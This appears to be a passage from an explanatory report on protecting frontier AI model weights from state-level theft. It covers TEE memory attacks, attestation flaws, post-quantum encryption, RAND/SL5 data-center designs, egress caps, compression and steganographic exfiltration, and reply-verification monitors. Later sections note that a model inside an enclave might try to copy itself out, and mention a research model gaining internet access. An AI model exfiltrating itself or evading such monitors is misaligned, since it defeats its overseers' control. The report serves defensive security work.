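| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Intel and AMD servers with newer DDR5 memory | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |

WireTap extracted the key in less than 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. Earlier researchers had estimated that equipment for this kind of attack cost around $170,000. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built theirs from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a simple soldering iron.

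All three attacks exploit the fact that server processors always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same result. An attacker who watches the memory can therefore recognize repeated values without decrypting them, and use the pattern to work out a secret key. Battering RAM also redirects memory accesses so that two addresses lead to the same place. An older Intel design for personal computers changed the encryption with every write, but it could protect only 512 megabytes. Intel dropped the per-write change to protect up to a terabyte on servers.

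A stolen attestation key is more useful to a weight thief than anything else in the server's memory, because it lets the thief pass off an unprotected computer as a protected one. If the thief has also copied the encrypted weights, the key service may accept the false report and release the data key. Chuang and colleagues passed NVIDIA's attestation check while running GPU programs without any protection, by presenting a report from a GPU in another computer. This broke the link between processor and GPU that key release depends on, though they did not break the GPU's own security or steal a company's model.

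The manufacturers replied that they had never promised to stop such attacks. Intel (2025) classed WireTap and Battering RAM as outside the scope of its memory encryption and declined to issue a CVE. It kept that position after TEE.fail. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) likewise excludes physical attacks and announces no fix. Intel notes that an integrity-checking mode on newer processors gives additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM, but does not offer it as a remedy for WireTap or TEE.fail.

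Their position is consistent with their earlier documents, but it is a problem for owners of valuable models. RAND's requirements for confidential computing at SL4 and SL5, as listed by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, include protection against physical attacks. Today's server processors do not meet that requirement without guards, locks and cameras.

How much this matters depends on where the server is. In a well-guarded data center, an attacker would need an insider, and researchers at KU Leuven name maintenance staff and government surveillance as possible routes. A model installed on a customer's premises is much more exposed, because the customer can open the server at leisure. Pattern Labs and Anthropic present such installations as one use of confidential inference, but the 2025 attacks are strong evidence against relying on it there.

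The key service can at least check who runs the machine. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) describes a system in which an organization signs the unique identifier of each processor in its data centers. The key service compares the identifier in the attestation report with the signed list and refuses any other machine, so a thief can't use a key stolen from a processor in their own workshop. The check added about 5 milliseconds with Intel's TDX. Intel has a similar system for its own processors. Neither system protects against an insider who can reach a machine on the list.

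### An attack that needs no physical access

In May 2026, Shen and Qin showed in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* that software alone could defeat attestation on AMD's EPYC Milan processors. They extracted the secret from which the processors derive their attestation keys. The attacker needs full control of the host and the ability to replace its firmware, for example through the BMC. AMD cannot dismiss this as a physical attack, because confidential computing is meant to protect data from an attacker who controls the host.

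AMD designed the keys so that a flaw in old firmware would not endanger newer versions. Each firmware version gets its own key, and nobody can calculate a newer key from an older one. But all the keys come from the same root secret, so someone who has that secret can forge a report for any version, and a key service that requires the latest firmware would accept it.

Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on Milan, the first generation with SEV-SNP. A list of approved processors would not necessarily stop it, since an intruder could extract the secret from a server already on the list. The safest course is to keep sensitive weights off Milan servers. On other hardware, the result is another reason to isolate BMCs.

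### Quantum computers and weights in transit

Two machines that open a TLS connection first agree on a secret key, then encrypt the data with AES. This key exchange usually relies on mathematical problems that a large enough quantum computer could solve. An attacker could record the connection now and decrypt it when such a computer exists, a strategy known as "harvest now, decrypt later."

Stored weights are safer because quantum computers have less effect on AES. The best general quantum attack roughly halves the effective key length, so a 256-bit key would still give about 128 bits of security. AI has not weakened AES much either. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) describes an improved attack that an Anthropic model found on a version of AES-128 with 7 of its 10 rounds. The attack requires the victim to encrypt 2^105 blocks of the attacker's choice, or about 6 × 10^32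 bytes.

Key delivery is again the weak point. In the key release steps above, the service encrypts the data key with a temporary public key. If the temporary key and the surrounding TLS connection both use older methods, someone who recorded the exchange and stole the encrypted weights could eventually decrypt both. The owner therefore needs to upgrade the link to the key service as well as the links that carry checkpoints.

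NIST's standard replacement for key exchange is ML-KEM. Its security depends on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. At its highest security level, ML-KEM adds about 3 kilobytes to each connection, a negligible amount compared with a 1.2-terabyte checkpoint.

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published a quantum attack on problems of the kind behind ML-KEM, found by an unreleased Claude model. The attack takes quasi-polynomial time, which means that its cost grows much more slowly with the size of the problem than an exponential attack's does. As a simplified illustration, compare an attack that takes 2^n steps with one that takes n^(log₂ n):

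| Size of problem, n | 2^n steps | n^(log₂ n) steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 2^1,024 | 2^100 |
| 2,048 | 2^2,048 | 2^121 |

Doubling the size squares the amount of work the first attack requires but adds only 21 to the exponent for the second. Larger lattice keys may therefore add less protection against quantum computers than cryptographers had expected.

The real attack is not yet useful at the sizes people use. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a panel of cryptographers, concludes that the attack needs vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks on ML-KEM, which were already far out of reach. Anthropic found no improvement in attacks by ordinary computers. But the panel thinks improvements are likely in the near future, and nobody knows whether they will make the attack practical. On December 3, NIST (2026) issued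 a statement on the implications of recent research for cryptographic security.

The panel advises organizations to continue moving to post-quantum methods, because a quantum computer could break the older ones with far fewer resources. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight companies, including Amazon, Google and Oracle, endorsed US government guidance to speed up the move to NIST's post-quantum standards. CyberScoop reports that the government will formally deprecate older methods such as RSA by 2030, which gives federal agencies a deadline.

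CIRG also recommends the highest security level that an application can support, and hybrids that combine methods based on different mathematics. Many current hybrids pair ML-KEM with an elliptic-curve method, which helps if someone finds a way to break ML-KEM with an ordinary computer. This pairing would not help against a quantum attack on lattices, because the same quantum computer could also break the elliptic-curve method.

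A simpler option for a company moving weights between its own sites is to install a shared 256-bit AES key at both sites in person and encrypt each checkpoint with it before sending it over TLS. An attacker who recorded the transfer would then have to break AES as well as TLS. Installing keys in person becomes awkward with many sites or outside partners, which need a key exchange instead. In either case, the company should be able to replace a broken method without stopping its operations, which NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) calls crypto agility.

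### How long stolen ciphertext stays valuable

A thief who records encrypted weights today benefits only if they are still valuable when the encryption can be broken. The owner is at risk if the weights' useful life plus the time needed to upgrade the encryption is longer than the time until a quantum computer can break the current encryption. For example, if a model stays valuable for three years and the upgrade takes two, the owner is at risk if such a computer arrives within five years.

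Stolen model weights probably stay useful to a commercial rival for only a short time. In 2019, OpenAI at first withheld the full version of GPT-2 because it feared misuse, and far stronger models are now free to download. A model recorded in 2026 and decrypted in 2036 would probably be just as outdated. Some models stay sensitive for longer, however. A model trained on patient records may have memorized details that will still be private in ten years, and a model that can help design a weapon doesn't become less dangerous because better models exist. Owners of such models have the strongest reason to upgrade their encryption first.

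For most models, the greater danger is that the thief gets the key much sooner by breaking into the key service. The owner can limit this danger by making old checkpoints permanently unreadable. This requires destroying the master key that encrypts the checkpoints' data keys, including any backups of it. Deleting a checkpoint's data key from storage isn't enough, because a thief who copied the checkpoint probably copied the encrypted data key beside it. If each month of training has its own master key, the owner can re-encrypt the data keys of the few checkpoints worth keeping under another master key and then destroy the old one. Of the 523 checkpoints that Lablup counted, perhaps a dozen would need to be kept.

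## Design studies for stopping state-level theft of weights

Encryption and attestation make weights harder to read, but a well-funded state may get past both with a stolen key, a hardware flaw or a recruited employee. Several groups have therefore designed data centers meant to keep the weights from leaving even after an attacker has gained access to them. The designs are based on interviews, engineering judgment and arithmetic, which are enough to work out which measures fit together and what they would require of an operator, but only attacks on a finished facility could show whether the designs work.

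### How RAND built its levels

Most of this work builds on the 2024 RAND study that defined SL1 to SL5. RAND interviewed 32 experts, or 31 according to the study's conclusion. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, and the rest were government security specialists, industry security experts, independent AI experts and two insider-threat specialists.

From these interviews and published sources, the team compiled 38 ways to steal weights, in nine groups:

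- running unauthorized code
- using stolen passwords or keys
- breaking the access control system itself
- going around it, for example by finding a forgotten copy
- attacks specific to AI, such as distillation
- wiretaps, leaked signals and ways into isolated networks
- physical break-ins
- tampering by suppliers
- bribery, extortion and planted job applicants

The team looked for a real case of each attack. It kept a few attacks that had no public case because most of the experts who commented thought them likely, or because several said secret cases existed. The experts then rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible each attack was for each of the five classes of attacker. The published scores roughly reflect the center of the experts' opinions and are not calculated averages. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the attacks.

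RAND assigned each measure to the lowest security level at which attackers could carry out the attack it blocks. Eight attacks scored 1 for all attackers up to the level of criminal syndicates and insiders but higher for states, so protection against them begins at SL4.

| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the weights are | A few centrally managed locations | Physically separate machines used for nothing else | A completely isolated network, or tamperproof devices that run the model but cannot release it |
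| Who can get to them | 100 people through a limited interface, 50 directly in an isolated room | No one or two people without further approval | Nobody alone |
| Data allowed out | For researchers' own code, for example 1 percent of the weights' size a year | For all connections together, for example 5 percent a year, enforced by hardware | 50 gigabytes a month from the isolated network, after review by several people |
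| Independent layers of defense | Two | Four | Eight |

An independent layer should hold even if all the others fail. RAND calls for so many at the higher levels because it expects states to have a stock of flaws unknown to manufacturers.

Expert judgment is a reasonable basis for such a list, because many state attacks stay secret. National security specialists told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. But the experts agreed least about the strongest attackers, so SL4 and SL5 are the least certain parts of the scale. The experts had a "heated debate" about limits on outgoing data. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal service, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate users.

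### The SL5 Standard

RAND named the measures for SL5 but left much of the engineering open, and the SL5 Task Force took up that work in 2025. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists decision-makers from AI laboratories, data center operators, chip providers and security researchers among the participants. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the group's first draft, published in March as an overlay on SP 800-53. It covers only what takes years to arrange, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. The group wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

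The draft is written for a laboratory whose models do most of its AI research. Thiergart and colleagues argue that such a laboratory would gain more from using its best models internally than from selling access to them. It could then keep its network disconnected from all outside networks, an arrangement called an air gap. Offices and data centers in different cities could still join the isolated network over encrypted links, but people would use it only from hardened rooms with no wireless devices and, where safety codes allow, no windows.

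Within this network, the weights sit in smaller isolated areas called weight enclaves. An enclave contains only the systems that need direct access to the weights, including those for training, inference and research into how the model works internally. Each enclave occupies a single facility, and no network link may join two enclaves directly.

A researcher with a new training method would work roughly as follows:

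1. The researcher writes the code outside the enclave and tries it on a less sensitive model. AI models can also write and run experiments here, in confined machines with few privileges.
2. The code goes through testing, and the laboratory signs it. Notebooks and other interactive coding tools are banned inside the enclave.
3. Two people authorize the operation if it is one that the laboratory considers critical. At least one of them must be a specially vetted custodian of the weights.
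4. The accelerators (GPUs or similar chips) check the signature before they run the code.
5. Software inside the enclave reduces the results to what the researcher needs and sends them out over a link with a fixed maximum speed.

The accelerators have to protect themselves even from the server they are installed in. Data reaches each chip encrypted, and the chip blocks the server's access to its memory before decrypting anything. The links between chips are also encrypted. Current products fall short of this. Thiergart and colleagues note that memory isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs still depends on a trusted execution environment in the main processor. Requiring signed code also leaves a gap, because an intruder might run approved operations in an order that leaks data. Chip makers would need years to build in a remedy, so the group advises laboratories to negotiate with them while a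 chip is still being designed.

Traffic between facilities passes through two encryption devices in a row, made by different manufacturers, so if one has a flaw or hidden backdoor, the other still protects the traffic. The method is inexpensive in principle, but both devices must keep up with the link's speed, and a failure in either one cuts the connection.

### The arithmetic of an outbound cap

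The limit on outgoing data, or egress limit, is the one measure that still helps after an attacker has defeated the others. The hardware physically cannot send faster than a set rate, so an intruder with full control of the software gains nothing by changing settings. The time needed to copy a model is

time = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ rate

A model with one trillion 8-bit parameters takes up one terabyte. Copying it takes 80 seconds at 100 gigabits per second, 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second and about 93 days at 1 megabit per second. For a model of this size, RAND's example for SL4 would allow 50 gigabytes a year. At that rate, about 12.7 kilobits per second, a full copy would take 20 years.

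RAND's SL5 limit of 50 gigabytes a month is twelve times as high as the other limit for the same one-terabyte model. The two limits would be equal for a 12-terabyte model. A thief who used all of RAND's limit could steal the one-terabyte model in 20 months, so the extra protection has to come from the people who review everything that leaves.

The limit also has to cover all copies of the model together. If ten enclaves hold the same weights and each may send 1 megabit per second, an attacker inside all ten could copy a tenth of the weights from each and finish in nine days instead of 93. RAND's SL4 limit applies to the total across all of a protected site's connections. Thiergart and colleagues leave the threshold to be set according to the size of the model and the expected attacker.

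### How compression helps the thief

A thief can compress the weights before sending them. Companies already compress models to run them more cheaply, often to 4 bits per parameter, which halves the copying time for an 8-bit model. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) observed in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that a thief can compress much further because, unlike a company running the model, the thief doesn't need it to work well immediately and can repair the damage later with extra training.

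The method divides the weights into small groups and replaces each group with the closest entry in a short list of typical patterns. It then does the same with the remaining error, up to four times. The thief would send only the lists and the entry numbers, rebuild an approximate copy of the weights elsewhere, and train the model for a while on ordinary text.

A model with 1.5 billion parameters, compressed to 1.15 bits per parameter and then trained on a billion tokens, scored 54.9 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 56.5 percent for the original. Random weights given the same training scored 25.6 percent, about the same as guessing, so the stolen information did carry the model's knowledge. Brown and colleagues describe the compression as 16-fold, although going from 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold.

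A model with 7 billion parameters fared worse, falling from 70.5 to 48.5 percent at about 1.5 bits per parameter. It received only a twentieth as much repair training, so the two results are hard to compare. The team also suggests that a 70-billion-parameter model could shrink 160-fold, to 0.1 bits per parameter. They based that figure only on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals and did not run the compressed model through their tests.

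For the trillion-parameter model, these rates would give the following copying times:

| Bits per parameter | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 1 megabit per second | At 50 gigabytes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 93 days | 20 years |
| 4 | 500 gigabytes | 1.1 hours | 46 days | 10 years |
| 1.15 | 144 gigabytes | 19 minutes | 13 days | 2.9 years |
| 0.1 (speculative) | 12.5 gigabytes | 100 seconds | 28 hours | 3 months |

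RAND had advised operators to assume that the useful size of the weights is at most a tenth of their size in memory. The experiment on the smaller model suggests that this margin is about right for a patient thief today, but that even modest improvements in compression could make it too small.

Brown and colleagues retrained a model to make its weights hard to compress, but compression became only 3 to 10 percent harder. They had more success with a hidden watermark that records where and when a copy was made. The watermark took a tenth of a second to compute for one layer and survived ordinary retraining, but they did not test whether it survives deliberate attempts to remove it. A watermark can help investigators trace a stolen model, but it does not stop the theft.

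### A busy service needs more than the cap allows

A very slow link is workable for a laboratory that keeps its model to itself, but not for a company with millions of customers. Brown and colleagues assume 100 million daily users who each receive ten pages of text, or 240,000 bits, a day. Serving them takes about 278 megabits per second on average, roughly 22,000 times the limit in RAND's SL4 example for a one-terabyte model. That limit would be enough for about 4,600 of these users. At 278 megabits per second, an attacker could copy out the whole model in eight hours.

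An attacker who controls the servers could hide the weights in normal-looking replies to fake accounts, a technique called steganography. Traffic would stay at its usual level, so it would not exceed a cap sized to customers' needs. Brown and colleagues estimate the time this would take from the size of the model, the number of fake accounts, how much data each one receives and the share of each reply that can hold hidden data. Their example has a model of 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits, 200,000 fake accounts and replies that can each be one-tenth hidden data.

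| What each account receives a day | Full-size weights | Compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 16 years | 188 days |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, one image and 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |

If defenders have a 0.1 percent chance of noticing the attack each day, a theft that takes 16 years succeeds about once in 400 attempts, and one that takes 188 days succeeds 83 percent of the time. These figures are rough, because a compression factor of 32 noticeably damaged even the small model and the calculation assumes that a faster thief is no easier to notice. But the difference between text and images is so large that a company could gain a lot by keeping the weights on servers that send out only text, and generating images and speech elsewhere.

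Compressing the text allows a tighter cap on outgoing data. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) argues that language compresses much better than weights do, so a limit can restrict a thief more than a customer. It proposes that the most capable model answer only short questions from a weaker model outside, within a fixed budget of bits. The weaker model then writes the full reply, which would fall short of what the most capable model could have written by an amount that depends on the task.

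### Checking replies for hidden data

Another response is to leave the replies at full length and check them. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a check that relies on a language model's random choices being repeatable. The model gives each possible next token a probability, and the server picks one with random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. A second, trusted server with the same prompt and seed can work out which token the first server should have sent, and a different token may be carrying hidden data.

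The trusted server can process a finished reply in one pass, typically with three to ten times the throughput of generating it token by token. It needs its own copy of the model, so the operator must guard one more set of weights.

Honest servers also produce mismatches, because GPUs round numbers slightly differently from run to run. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) measured this on four models. Only 0.4 to 1.75 percent of tokens differed, but 41 to 87 percent of honest replies contained at least one mismatch, so raising an alarm at every mismatch would give operators constant false alarms.

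Rinberg and colleagues therefore score how plausible each token is, given the seed and ordinary rounding errors. On a model with 30 billion parameters, they cut the share of traffic that could carry hidden data to less than 0.5 percent. This would slow a thief at least 200-fold, so in their example, copying a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The example assumes 1,000 "Gb" of traffic a day, which fits only if "Gb" means gigabytes. Their paper also gives the false alarm rate as 0.01 in one place and 0.01 percent in another, a hundredfold difference that matters for a service that sends billions of tokens.

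Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues combine weak evidence over many replies. Their monitor keeps a running score that starts at 1 and triggers an alarm at 200. In a simplified version, suppose honest replies look suspicious at most 10 percent of the time. The monitor can then multiply the score by up to 5.5 for each suspicious reply and halve it for each normal one. Honest traffic does not raise the score on average, since 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, but four suspicious replies in a row would take it from 1 past 200 and set off the alarm. The chance that the monitor ever raises a false alarm is below 1 percent, provided that the traffic resembles the traffic used to set up the monitor.

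The monitor caught every simulated attack by an intruder who did not know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 replies. An alarm based on the earlier scoring rule missed all of these attacks and went off on every honest stream in the same test. An intruder who knows the seed is harder to catch, because they can limit their changes to tokens that were nearly tied. On one model, such an intruder leaked 0.03 bits per token for 250 replies without being detected.

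At that rate, with 200,000 accounts receiving ten pages a day, copying the trillion-parameter model would take about 540 years at 8 bits per parameter, or 78 years at 1.15 bits. Stealing a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,400 tokens, or a few long answers. Reply checking therefore works well against bulk theft through customers' replies, but poorly against the theft of keys or short pieces of code.

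### Data centers built only for inference

In August 2026, about five months after the SL5 draft, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposed a narrower kind of facility that only runs finished models. The facility is divided into strictly separated parts, and data diodes control what passes between them.

A data diode lets data travel in only one direction. A common design has a light source at one end of an optical fiber and only a light sensor at the other, so nothing can travel back whatever the software does. *Broadcast Zero-Trust Edge Computing* (Srinivasan and Vasu, 2026) distinguishes this hardware from an ordinary connection with outgoing traffic switched off, which is one-way only as long as the software works as intended. It also lists remaining dangers, including harmful data sent in the permitted direction, insiders, and equipment altered before delivery.

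An inference center has to receive questions and send answers, so it needs a path in each direction. A data diode on the incoming path stops weights from leaving that way, and one on the outgoing path stops an attacker from using it to send commands in. Answers could still carry hidden data out, and a diode doesn't limit how much traffic passes through it, so the outgoing path also needs a cap on volume.

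RAND also calls for formal verification of the most important components. Engineers write down exactly what a component may do, then prove mathematically that the design never does anything else. This is realistic for a small device that passes on questions and answers in a fixed format, but not for a training system with millions of lines of code that change every day. A proof also covers only what the engineers wrote down, so it could miss a leak through heat or power use.

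Its researchers state that such centers can be built today with proven technology, whereas the SL5 Task Force is aiming for 2028 or 2029. The two groups are describing different jobs:

| | SL5 Standard | Secure inference data center |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Training, research and internal use of models | Running a trained model |
| Software | Changes often, with signed code near the weights | Fixed |
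| Outside connections | None | Limited, through data diodes |
| Main unsolved problems | Suitable accelerators, harmful training data, training across sites | Detailed design and a prototype |
| Intended users | Frontier laboratories | National security, emergency services and pilot projects |

When software doesn't have to change, its builders can remove every feature the model doesn't need and verify what remains. But a laboratory that trains models has to let in new code and huge amounts of outside data. Thiergart and colleagues require the laboratory to hold and screen all outside data in a separate area before letting it in, but acknowledge that nobody can yet reliably detect data that a skilled attacker has designed to corrupt a model.

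The claim that the inference center "can be built today" is also weaker than it sounds, because RAND's next step is for others to begin detailed design and prototyping. And if a state copied the weights while the laboratory was training the model, moving them to the center afterward would not undo the theft.

The agenda for a July 2026 workshop at NIST, the U.S. standards agency, listed a talk on the SL5 overlay, followed by one from RAND on SL3 (NIST, 2026).

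### What laboratories say they do

Two published estimates, neither based on an audit, put the leading companies well below SL5. Thiergart (2025) judged in a May talk that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, with some much further behind. *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026), a commentary, places the leading companies at roughly SL3.

Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had begun to limit the outbound bandwidth of the systems that hold its weights. It described these controls as preliminary and expected to lower the limits until it would be very difficult to steal the weights before someone noticed. Its staff have kept working on the problem. Keri Warr co-wrote both studies of reply checking, and several employees contributed to the SL5 Standard. The announcement gave no rate and none of these documents gives the current limits, so outsiders cannot calculate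 how long copying the weights would take.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) states that the company does its frontier training without live internet access and that its strongest models continually test the containment. OpenAI had paused training that September after a research model gained limited internet access. The change was therefore a response to what a model might do, but it also closes a route for stealing weights.

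Training without live internet access is not the same as training behind an air gap, because the training network may still connect to offices or other company systems that are online, and an intruder could go through those. Cutting off internet access during training also doesn't protect the finished model, which has to run on servers that customers can reach. For those servers, caps on outgoing data and checks on the model's replies matter more.

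### Costs and open problems

**Research speed.** Researchers would lose notebooks, quick fixes and many of their usual tools when working with the weights. RAND found that popular software for debugging and for studying models' internals gives users full access to the weights. RAND's rules forbid such access from SL3 upward unless the work takes place on an isolated network. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that protecting research ideas from states could also restrict remote work and travel. In her talk, Thiergart warned that separating teams as strictly as secret government programs usually do would have "prohibitive productivity costs," and that engineers would refuse to move to remote data centers.

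The SL5 Standard leaves a large area outside the enclaves where people and models can experiment freely, to limit how much security slows research. Nobody has measured how much slower a laboratory would become. A company that expects to lose its lead by slowing down has a reason to wait for its competitors to adopt SL5 first, so the task force wants SL5 to be an option that laboratories can switch on later.

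**Training across several sites.** A full set of 16-bit gradients for a trillion-parameter model is two terabytes, twice the size of the 8-bit weights. A link fast enough to exchange gradients every few seconds could also be used to steal the weights in seconds. At 1 megabit per second, a single exchange would take 185 days.

Thiergart and colleagues therefore require encrypted drives, carried by hand, for anything above the cap. One two-terabyte drive a day would average 185 megabits per second, far more than the capped link. But the sites would then exchange results only once a day, too rarely for ordinary training. The group suggests that some reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from the results, might work with daily exchanges, but calls this speculative. It also asks whether two good encryptors might make a fast link safe enough. The answer matters a great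 deal to companies already spreading their training over several sites.

To guard against insiders, the draft allows only the most thoroughly vetted employees to enter the secure rooms unescorted, and two of them must always be present. A private company cannot investigate people as deeply as a government can, so Thiergart and colleagues think government help may be necessary. In her talk, Thiergart called US security clearances too slow for the industry, which also employs many people who are not US citizens.

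Two vetted people working together could defeat many of these controls, and a bandwidth cap would not stop even one of them from passing on a training technique. A capable model working inside an enclave is another possible insider threat, since it might try to copy itself out. The cap would slow this as much as any other theft of weights, but the first draft has no measures specifically for misbehaving models.

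No one has published a test of a working SL5 facility, and neither the standard nor RAND's summary of its inference design reports an attack on a prototype. Parts of these designs would be fairly easy to test. RAND suggests placing software beside the weights that constantly tries to send data to an outside address. An operator could also load a dummy model of the right size, give a skilled team full control of the servers, and measure how much of the model the team extracts in a month. If the cap on outbound data works, that amount should never exceed the capped rate multiplied by the time. Testing whether the staff, chips and suppliers would withstand a billion-dollar operation is much harder, because no private team has the resources to imitate one.
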